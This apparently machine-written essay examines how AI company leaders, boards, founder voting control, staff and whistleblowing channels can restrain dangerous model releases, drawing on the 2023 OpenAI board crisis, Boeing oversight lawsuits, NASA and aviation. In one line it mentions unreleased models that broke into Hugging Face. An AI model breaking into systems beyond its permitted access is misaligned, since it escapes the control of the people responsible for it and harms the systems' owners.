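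In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, arguing that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The proposal faced political opposition from President Trump, who called such appeals a "hoax" that would help China. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

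Earlier in 2026, though, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to unilaterally hold back a new model. Fortune (2026) attributes this to competition. The two positions are consistent if Amodei believes that slowing down is right but that doing it alone would only let someone less careful win. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes other executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race by themselves and are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Market pressure looks like the best single explanation for this part of the record, because the leaders themselves cite it and their companies' behaviour mostly fits.

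### Fears that came before the companies

Some critics think that leaders' warnings about AI are insincere and meant to advertise their products or to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he warned on a podcast about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

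Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no product to sell. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If researchers outside the companies are as worried as the leaders, we don't need a special explanation for the leaders' fear.

This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, because in 2013 he didn't need to sound frightened to recruit researchers. The evidence for Altman is weaker. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. But in the same email he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Marantz says that the best researchers were frightened of the technology, so a founder who wanted to recruit them had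 to sound frightened too.

A leader can sincerely fear AI and still be ambitious. Altman's email went on to say that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A leader who thinks AI could destroy or dominate the world has a stronger reason to want control of it than one who thinks it is ordinary software. Alexander's argument therefore counts against the theory of a marketing plot, but it leaves open whether leaders' personal motives affect safety decisions.

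His essay also contains one of the few useful comparisons of AI leaders, between Amodei and Brockman. In 2017, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a catastrophic race, and told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to questions such as "How do we win?" Alexander describes a lasting conflict between Amodei and Brockman, in which Amodei constantly insisted that their work was too dangerous to release and Brockman usually got his way.

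Amodei and Brockman worked at OpenAI at the same time and in the same market, but apparently wanted different things. If one of them had run the company alone, it might well have made different decisions about what to release. This supports the premise that leaders differ and comes closer to the counterfactual test than anything in the trial.

But the two men had different jobs. Amodei worked mainly on safety, while Brockman had to raise money, and each might have argued the other's case if they had swapped roles. Hedley had also been hired by Amodei and was recalling the conversation years later. Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk gives a different impression of him. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Even this is hard to interpret, because he listed safety work among the ways to keep the "moral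 high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

### What employees said in November 2026

The most recent evidence comes from people inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

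The New Voice of Ukraine summarised the article as an accusation that management puts "the drive to win the tech race" first, but Mills's sources spoke of profits. The difference matters for judging motive, because a leader who puts profit first is responding to a market incentive, while one who puts winning first may be competing for status. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports researchers saying that the companies focus too much on racing, but companies race for money as well as status.

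The complaint that executives are out of touch is different because it concerns their estimate of the danger, which is $p$ in the decision rule. An out-of-touch leader's $p$ is too low, perhaps because of overconfidence, flattery, or spending the day with investors instead of test results. Staff who run the tests are well placed to notice that an executive underrates a danger, but less likely to know why. People who are very worried may also have been more willing to speak to a journalist.

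OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company may hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The point about internal models is fair, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Because unreleased models can be dangerous, leaders also make important safety decisions before outsiders can see a launch.

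### The missing comparison group

Suppose that half of all founders are unusually hungry for control, and that 80% of those founders demand a majority stake when their company needs money. If 60% of other founders do the same, a demand for a majority stake raises the probability that a founder is unusually hungry for control only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4). If just 10% of other founders do it, the probability rises to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9). Musk's email could therefore be weak or strong evidence of his character, depending on how often other founders make the same demand in the same situation, and the trial record does not include that figure.

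Evidence from lawsuits can make AI leaders look worse than they are, because lawyers search private messages for the most damaging lines. If one message in a thousand from an ordinary founder sounds greedy or vain, a search of 10,000 will turn up about ten. Leaders who haven't been sued, or whose companies keep fewer records, will look more modest whether or not they are. This is one reason not to rank Altman, Musk and Brockman below leaders such as Hassabis, about whom much less private material has been released.

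The same problem affects the evidence of restraint. To give Amodei or Altman personal credit for holding back a model, we would need to know how many other people in their position would have released it. Companies also have little reason to announce that they decided not to train a model, so the public record probably misses some of the most careful decisions as well as some of the most reckless.

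Researchers could get better evidence by collecting existing emails from foun
disputes in other industries, mixing them with the 2017 OpenAI messages, removing the names, and asking readers to rate how much each writer wanted control or recognition. If the ratings did not distinguish the AI founders from the rest, the 2017 messages would show only the ambition typical of founders. Linking such ratings to safety decisions would be harder, because it would require records of how leaders at several companies responded to similar test results. A change of leader would also help show whether a leader's personality affects these decisions, but when OpenAI replaced Altman in 2023, he returned within days, too soon to see whether a successor would have decided differently.

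## Boards and voting control

In most companies, the board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss one who overrates a safeguard or wants a launch for personal glory. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so whoever controls the votes can replace the board.

### What a board needs

In the earlier example of the decision rule, a 4% chance of a disaster with a loss of 50 outweighs the company's gain of 1, but an ambitious chief executive with a personal payoff of 1.5 releases the model anyway. Independent directors, who don't share that payoff, would reject the release, so their independence removes the effect of ambition.

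A board's power to block a release does nothing about overconfidence if the directors get their estimate of the danger from the chief executive. If she tells them that the chance of disaster is only 1.5%, they will approve the release. An ambitious chief executive could get the same approval by quoting that figure without believing it. So the directors also need information from other sources, and enough expertise to understand it.

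Directors' expertise can improve the information a board receives, even if they don't use it to analyse projects themselves. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model in which a chief executive wants to make investments that waste shareholders' money. If the directors are experienced, she worries that they will do their own analysis, so she gives them more accurate information to discourage it. But she tells them only enough to keep them from looking further, which may be a problem if what she leaves out concerns a rare disaster.

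Finally, the board needs to be able to dismiss the chief executive and have the dismissal hold. In Goel and Thakor's model of how companies choose leaders, the board dismisses chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid. If everyone knows that a dismissal would fail, a chief executive can ignore the board's objections.

A board that meets all four conditions could still approve a dangerous release if its directors consider only the harm to the company. Whether they should also consider harm to other people depends on the law and the company's founding documents.

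### Overconfident leaders under stronger boards

In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to have an audit committee made up only of independent directors. Around the same time, stock exchanges began requiring a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Some companies already met these standards, so researchers could compare them with the companies that had to reform. If independent directors restrain overconfident leaders, those leaders should have changed their behaviour mainly in the second group.

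In *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda looked for this pattern in about 22,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1992 and 2012. They judged confidence mainly by the stock options chief executives had kept. Before the reforms, confident chief executives spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industry. Afterwards, this extra spending fell by about three quarters, or by 63% when the researchers compared each company with its own past. They published a later version of the paper as *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015).

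Companies with confident leaders also became less risky and paid out more to shareholders. Before 2002, a leader's confidence made no clear difference to profits, but afterwards it was associated with higher profits. None of these changes appeared at companies that had complied with the rules in advance. The stock market crash of the time hit those companies too, which is evidence against the idea that it simply made everyone more cautious.

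However, the companies that already had independent boards may have differed in other ways, and perhaps had less wasteful spending to cut. The option measure is disputed too, but Banerjee and colleagues got similar results when they used press coverage instead.

The improvement in profits may be partly cosmetic. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, later research found that after 2002, companies with overconfident leaders continued to use accounting choices and spending cuts that made their results look better without adding long-term value. Evidence from lawsuits is more encouraging. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that investors were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, but that better governance reduced this risk. The executives also seemed to become more moderate after a lawsuit.

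Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, looked at one kind of decision, the purchase of another company. They counted a chief executive as overconfident if she was about to buy shares in her own company and lose money on them, relative to companies of a similar size, over the next 180 days. A strong board had between four and 12 members, most of them outsiders. The table gives the factor by which overconfidence multiplied the odds of an acquisition in a given year:

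| Board | Any acquisition | Acquisition in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Too large, or without a majority of outsiders | 1.5 | 2.24 |
| Strong | 1.11 | 1.49 |

The difference was statistically significant for acquisitions in another industry but just missed the usual standard for acquisitions in general (p = 0.051). An outsider majority on the board made no significant difference unless the board was also fairly small. Kolasinski and Li argue that independent directors have more power on a small board.

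Strong boards did not restrain chief executives whose share purchases turned out well, which suggests that directors can distinguish justified from unjustified confidence. A stronger board therefore may not block good ideas along with bad ones. But some of the leaders classed as overconfident were probably just unlucky, since share purchases can also lose money by chance.

Strong boards reduced the number of acquisitions that overconfident leaders made, but the remaining deals were no better. A similar board at an AI company might stop some dangerous releases without making the others safer.

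Kolasinski and Li also found that chief executives who had lost money on their own company's shares made fewer diversifying acquisitions afterwards. The finance chiefs described earlier barely changed their behaviour, even though their forecasts were repeatedly wrong. Perhaps executives learn more from losing their own money than from giving wrong answers in a survey.

### Women on boards and product recalls

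Product recalls are closer to safety decisions than acquisitions are, because delaying a recall can injure or kill customers. Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen (2021) studied 4,271 recalls by 92 American makers of medicines and medical devices between 2002 and 2013. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these products, gave the researchers data on how many days passed between a company learning of a defect and starting a recall.

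Roddel reports in *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* that companies with women on the board recalled the most dangerous products 28 days (35%) sooner than companies with all-male boards. These figures imply that companies with all-male boards took about 80 days and those with women on the board about 52. Companies with female directors also announced 120% more recalls for minor defects, which companies can often hide from the regulator.

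Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* controls for product quality, since more recalls could simply mean worse products. It also controls for sales, the number of products and each company's history of recalls. It compares each company with itself as its board changed, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain the result. But a company that was becoming more careful for some other reason might have both appointed more women and sped up its recalls.

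One woman on the board was enough to increase the number of minor recalls, but companies made severe recalls faster only when the board had at least two. Severe recalls cost a company more in penalties and lost share value, so the pressure to delay them is probably stronger. The researchers suggest that one woman may have too little influence to shape a decision that is risky for the company. If so, the finding may apply as much to lone dissenters in general as to women. An AI company that appoints one safety expert to its board might see little change in its most expensive decisions until a second one joins.

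### The legal duty to watch over safety

Directors can also be sued for failing to oversee a company's main risks. In Delaware, where Boeing and many other large American companies are incorporated, courts call this duty of oversight the Caremark duty. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting critical risks to the board, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. Plaintiffs have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, and not just that they were careless.

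A shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors became an important test of this duty. Two of the company's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down if that sensor failed. In September 2021, a Delaware judge allowed the shareholders' main claim to go ahead.

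According to the ruling summarised in *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021), Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. While Boeing developed the MAX, the directors were mainly concerned with how quickly and cheaply it could compete with a new Airbus model. Employees could report safety concerns internally, but the reporting system had no link to the board, so the engineers' worries never reached the directors.

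Boeing's directors learned about the first 737 MAX crash mainly from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The 2021 opinion *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* quotes his messages. He first wrote to the board about a week after the crash, in a half-page email that did not mention the MCAS software and concluded, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." When *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about MCAS, he told the directors that the article was "categorically false" and blamed the crew.

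The board first met to discuss the crash on 23 November, in a call that Muilenburg described as "optional" and that left no minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs. The second aircraft crashed about two weeks later.

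These facts come from a ruling on whether the lawsuit could proceed, so the judge had to give the shareholders the benefit of the doubt. The directors replied in their *Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only part of the record and that they remained confident about what the full record would show. The messages also don't show why Muilenburg was so reassuring, and he may have believed what he wrote. In an email to a colleague, he worried that changes to the flight manual might restrict "near-term deliveries", which looks more like market pressure than vanity.

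The case settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*, and neither Boeing nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. A lawsuit of this kind compensates a company for its directors' failures but does not compensate the families of those who died, and it may not cost the directors much if insurers pay.

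Boeing also agreed to reform its board. It created a committee on aerospace safety, appointed directors with relevant experience and split the jobs of chief executive and chair. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting.

In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because Boeing workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not replaced them. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, but this time they lost. Zurn (2026) ruled in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the directors' duty "does not demand omniscience" and that they had been attentive to safety.

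The shareholders had argued that dozens of reports about manufacturing problems should have alarmed the board. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represents Boeing, quote the court's agreement that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (2026). That makes sense as a rule for lawsuits, because directors might otherwise prefer to receive fewer reports. The case also shows a limit of information as a safeguard, since Boeing's directors went from hearing too little about safety to hearing a great deal, much of which had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

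The Caremark duty may offer even less protection against risks from AI. Zurn distinguishes between a board's duty to keep the company within the law and its judgement of business risks, which courts are very reluctant to second-guess. Aircraft makers must follow detailed safety rules, so ignoring a safety problem often means ignoring the law. Most risk management at frontier AI companies is still voluntary. If a board knowingly accepted a 4% chance of disaster and no law forbade it, a court might treat that as a business decision. More regulation would therefore constrain the company directly and also strengthen its directors' duty.

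### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known attempt by a board to remove the head of a frontier AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors such as Microsoft could not vote for its directors, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent.

On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). The directors said this had hindered their work and that they no longer had confidence in him. Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, said it "remains committed to Mira and their team"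 (O'Brien, 2023).

Over the weekend, Murati pushed the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence that Altman had done something wrong.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and Salesforce tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Most of OpenAI's employees wanted the board to resign, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). Sutskever, a director who had supported Altman's dismissal, said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

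Altman returned on 21 November, four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

If the review is right, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous release. But a board that cannot trust its chief executive also cannot trust what he says about safety tests, and some of Altman's critics allege that he misled directors about those tests.

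### Why the dismissal failed

OpenAI's directors were independent enough to dismiss a famous and successful chief executive, and investors could not vote them out for it. Sutskever's change of mind suggests that a director who also worked at the company and had to face his colleagues every day was less independent.

The directors' main complaint was that Altman was not telling them what they needed to know. If they were right, dismissing him was reasonable. But they did not convince the staff or even their own second choice of interim chief executive. Without evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the directors had uncovered a serious problem or merely fallen out with him.

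The board's expertise is harder to assess. One member was among the world's leading AI researchers, so the board had technical knowledge. But it seems not to have known how to replace a chief executive, since the interim one it appointed wanted her predecessor back.

The power of removal failed most clearly. The board dismissed Altman, but OpenAI depended on researchers who could leave and on a partner, Microsoft, that could hire them. Microsoft's offer also meant that if the directors upheld the dismissal, Altman might lead much of the same team there, where they would have no authority over him.

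Suppose that the directors put the chance of a disaster at 4% with Altman in charge of OpenAI, 2% under a successor who kept the staff, and 5% if the staff followed him to a company with less oversight. If $q$ is the probability that the staff stay, the risk after a dismissal is

$$2q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 3q$$

per cent. This is below 4% only if $q$ is greater than one third. On Friday, the directors could reasonably have expected most people to stay, but by Monday that was no longer plausible. They could then have thought that Altman was unfit for the job and still have concluded that taking him back was safer.

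The staff may have been right. Employees who had worked with Altman for years may have known more about him than some of the directors did, and a board can be as overconfident as a chief executive. Many employees also owned a stake in OpenAI that would lose value if the company fell apart. When staff can block a board from removing a chief executive, they can protect the company from a rash decision, but they can also keep a popular chief executive in place against the judgment of a careful board.

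A future board could improve its chances by collecting its evidence first, agreeing on a successor who has seen it, and preparing an explanation it can give the staff. It could also act earlier and on a smaller scale, for example by delaying a single release by a month, since employees are less likely to resign over that than over the loss of their leader.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

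In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, as Stokel-Walker explains. Other shareholders therefore cannot replace the board, however much of the company they own.

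OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. However, the California agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. In some ways, this power is more useful than the power to dismiss Altman, because the committee can overrule him on one decision without trying to replace him.

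Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation's 26% stake in the business adds to this problem, since delaying a model could reduce the foundation's money for charity. To limit the conflict, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

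Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove four of its seven directors. The trust has room for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but because the founders kept 50.1% of the vote when Anthropic went public in November 2026, in practice the founders choose those three.

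| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The trust appoints four, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a designated alternative | Unclear from the prospectus for its share sale |
| Who else can stop a release | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | A majority of the board, if it chooses to step in |

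Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who studies AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such decisions. A board can normally instruct the managers it appoints, but it may not hear about a release in time if they don't need its approval.

The trust's majority is also narrow. If the three directors chosen by the founders always support the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors have to agree before the board can overrule him. If each has an 80% chance of voting to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all four agree is 41% (0.8⁴). If the trust appointed all seven directors and each was equally willing, the chance of a majority would be 97%. In practice, the three might oppose the chief executive over a serious danger, and directors who discuss a problem do not decide independently.

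Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or leave them too close to the people they are supposed to check. The same worry applies to OpenAI, whose foundation has no shareholders or members of its own to replace directors who become too deferential.

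Outsiders can't easily judge how these arrangements work because, as Aprill points out, the companies don't have to publish much about their governance. OpenAI's committee might influence releases through private conversations, or it might approve everything the chief executive proposes. A public record of how often the committee asked for a delay, and whether it got one, would help show which is happening.

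### The case for and against founder control

Founders usually keep control of a listed company through a special class of shares with extra votes. If each of a founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction $f$ of the company has

$$\frac{10f}{10f + (1-f)} = \frac{10f}{1+9f}$$

of the votes. This is more than half as soon as $f$ exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. A founder who owns 14% of the shares has 62% of the votes.

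Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. Musk runs SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and controls most of SpaceX's votes. Both men could vote out any director who tried to dismiss them. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, but has to keep the confidence of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes and could replace him.

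According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share owned by a company they belong to, so their percentage does not shrink when they sell or give away their other shares. This voting power lapses if the company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

Founder control lets a leader resist investors who want a faster release. If leaders release models partly to keep their jobs, a founder whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to release one and might hold it back. Amodei's promise not to give in to commercial pressure is more believable because outside shareholders cannot outvote him and his co-founders.

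No founder controlled Boeing, yet its board still cared more about speed and cost than about safety. Giving ordinary shareholders more power over AI companies would not necessarily make those companies more careful.

Founder control only partly protects a company from market pressure. A founder with billions of dollars in shares gains from a successful launch just as other investors do, and investors can refuse to pay for more computing power even if they have no say over the board.

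The main argument against founder control is that nobody can remove a founder who turns out to be reckless. The votes that protect her from investors also prevent anyone else from restraining her ambition and overconfidence. The directors may disagree with her, but she can remove them.

The problem could get worse over time. If power and praise make leaders less willing to take advice, a founder who deserved her colleagues' trust in the first year may no longer deserve it fifteen years later. An ordinary board can respond by looking for a successor. If the founder controls the votes, the company has to wait until she leaves or gives them up, unless her special shares expire on a fixed date.

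Founder control also makes the outcome depend heavily on individual character, which is dangerous when several companies can each cause a disaster. Suppose each of five founders independently has an 80% chance of being careful. The chance that all five are careful is 33% (0.8⁵), so a careless founder probably has the final say in at least one company. Founder control is still an improvement if investors would have pushed all five companies into a dangerous release, but it is much worse than having boards that could restrain their leaders.

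Anthropic's structure is meant to protect the company from investors without giving any one founder unchecked power. The founders' votes keep investors from taking over, and the trust's four directors could in principle dismiss a founder who was chief executive. Sharing control among seven founders should also restrain any one of them, though they left OpenAI and built the company together, so they may share blind spots.

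Altman defeated OpenAI's board without holding a majority of the votes, because most of the staff were on his side. This suggests that even a founder with most of the votes could not ignore the staff. Researchers with rare skills can resign, and rivals will hire them, so a controlling founder who lost the staff's support could have much less power than the votes seem to give.

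## Internal dissent and protection for those who speak up

OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together. But few people would give up their jobs over a single test result, and a company can usually ignore one resignation. A dissent channel gives an employee a formal way to bypass her own managers and object without resigning.

### What a dissent channel has to do

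Suppose a tester thinks a model's safeguards are too weak, but the head of product still wants to launch it on Friday. A dissent channel has to get her objection to someone who can overrule him, require that person to answer before Friday, and protect her from punishment for raising it. If each of these works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

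A company can reject a tester's objection to a release. She may be mistaken, or may not know about a safeguard that another team has added. If each of 500 employees could veto a safe release, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one would almost certainly block it (the chance that none would is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%). But the tester still needs a reply with reasons from someone who has looked at her evidence.

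Objections to the chief executive's own decisions are the hardest to handle. A channel for raising them has to lead to the board, or outside the company if the chief executive controls the board. Anonymity also protects people less in these cases, because an objection may rely on a test result that only three employees have seen.

### Hotlines and later lawsuits

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed American companies have had to give employees a way to report accounting problems anonymously. Many pay an outside firm to run a hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider. Companies that received more reports had fewer major lawsuits and government fines afterwards, and paid out less.

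The two researchers gave the size of the effect in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier version of their paper. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

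Companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if more reports simply meant more problems. This suggests that all big companies have problems and that some hear about them in time. A chief executive who is proud that nobody complains may therefore be mistaking silence for a lack of problems.

However, well-run companies might both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case hotlines would explain little of the difference in lawbreaking. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance or more signs of earnings management in their accounts used their hotlines less. An experiment that gave hotlines to some companies and not others would show whether hotlines reduce lawbreaking, but the law already requires every listed company to have one.

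Hotline reports also mostly differ from disputes over how much risk is acceptable. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1%, or roughly 160,000, concerned workplace safety. A manager can check a report of a blocked fire exit in five minutes, but a tester who thinks a 4% risk of disaster is too high is disputing a judgement that the managers receiving the report may have made themselves.

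### Who uncovers corporate fraud

When managers are the problem, someone has to report it to people other than those managers. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read roughly 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (7%). Journalists and regulators of particular industries each exposed 13%, and shareholders exposed 3%.

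Dyck and colleagues think employees do well because they come across the evidence in their normal work, whereas an outsider has to search for it. The same should be true of AI companies, where staff see test results on models that nobody outside has used.

Of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many told reporters that they would not come forward again. In 45% of the cases the employee stayed anonymous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned retaliation, but the researchers found no evidence that the ban affected how often employees came forward. Their data ended only two years after the act passed.

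Money did seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

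Whistleblowing may also change a company's later conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017) compared companies that faced employees' allegations with companies that did not. The accused companies misreported their finances less, and the improvement lasted at least two years.

These findings cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't show how many employees noticed a fraud and kept quiet, or persuaded a manager to stop it. Fraud is also illegal, so an employee has a clear accusation to make and an agency to report it to. An employee who objects to the release of a dangerous AI model may have neither, because the release may not break any law.

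### NASA after the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about the refusal but did not send it up the chain of command. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

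The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that managers responsible for the schedule and the budget could also waive the shuttle's technical requirements. It recommended giving that power to an engineering authority with separate funding and no responsibility for the schedule. NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. It also adopted a formal process for dissenting opinions that lets engineers appeal as far as the head of the agency.

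The arrangement was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them but decided to launch. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two men recorded their objections but did not try to stop the flight, because they thought the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew. Discovery returned safely.

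In 2003, the engineers' concerns didn't get past middle managers. Three years later, an objection reached the top, Griffin answered it in public, and the objectors kept their jobs. But the final decision still belonged to one person, who was responsible for both schedule and safety. An overconfident administrator could have followed the same steps and launched a shuttle that was certain to fail. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, since Titan also made successful dives before it imploded.

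NASA also weakened the authority's independence in 2006 by moving it into the agency's regional centres, where engineers report through a centre's director rather than directly to the chief engineer. The engineers remain separate from programme managers, but a centre's director may depend on those managers' programmes for work.

### Teaching junior pilots to challenge captains

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of one, a senior instructor at the Dutch airline KLM, had begun to take off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody on the flight deck challenged him again.

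In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His colleagues mentioned the falling fuel level but did not insist, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American accident investigators recommended training captains to use their crew's advice and other crew members to be more assertive. United began this training in 1981. It became known as crew resource management, and regulators now require airlines to provide it.

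Flight crews practise in a simulator how to challenge a captain directly instead of hinting at a problem. A first officer learns to state the problem, propose a solution and repeat it if the captain doesn't respond. Many airlines teach that after two unanswered challenges the first officer should assume the captain is incapacitated and take control. Captains also learn to invite objections, because a junior pilot will soon stop challenging someone who reacts with contempt.

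Reviews of the training have found that crews like it, and that it improves their attitudes and their behaviour in simulators. It is harder to show that it prevents crashes, because accidents are rare and aircraft and warning systems improved over the same decades. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who studied the training for many years, found that its effects faded without regular practice, and that a small minority of pilots rejected it or came out with worse attitudes. A leader who treats criticism as an insult may be the least likely to benefit from it.

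The first officer also has advantages that an AI tester lacks. Both pilots can see the same instruments, both could die if they are wrong, and the first officer has a second set of controls. A tester can't take over a launch, and the chief executive may know about the test only from a summary. Training could still make an AI company's meetings more open. For example, executives could rehearse a launch decision in which a junior employee has been told to raise a hidden flaw. But training would not protect anyone the company later decided to fire.

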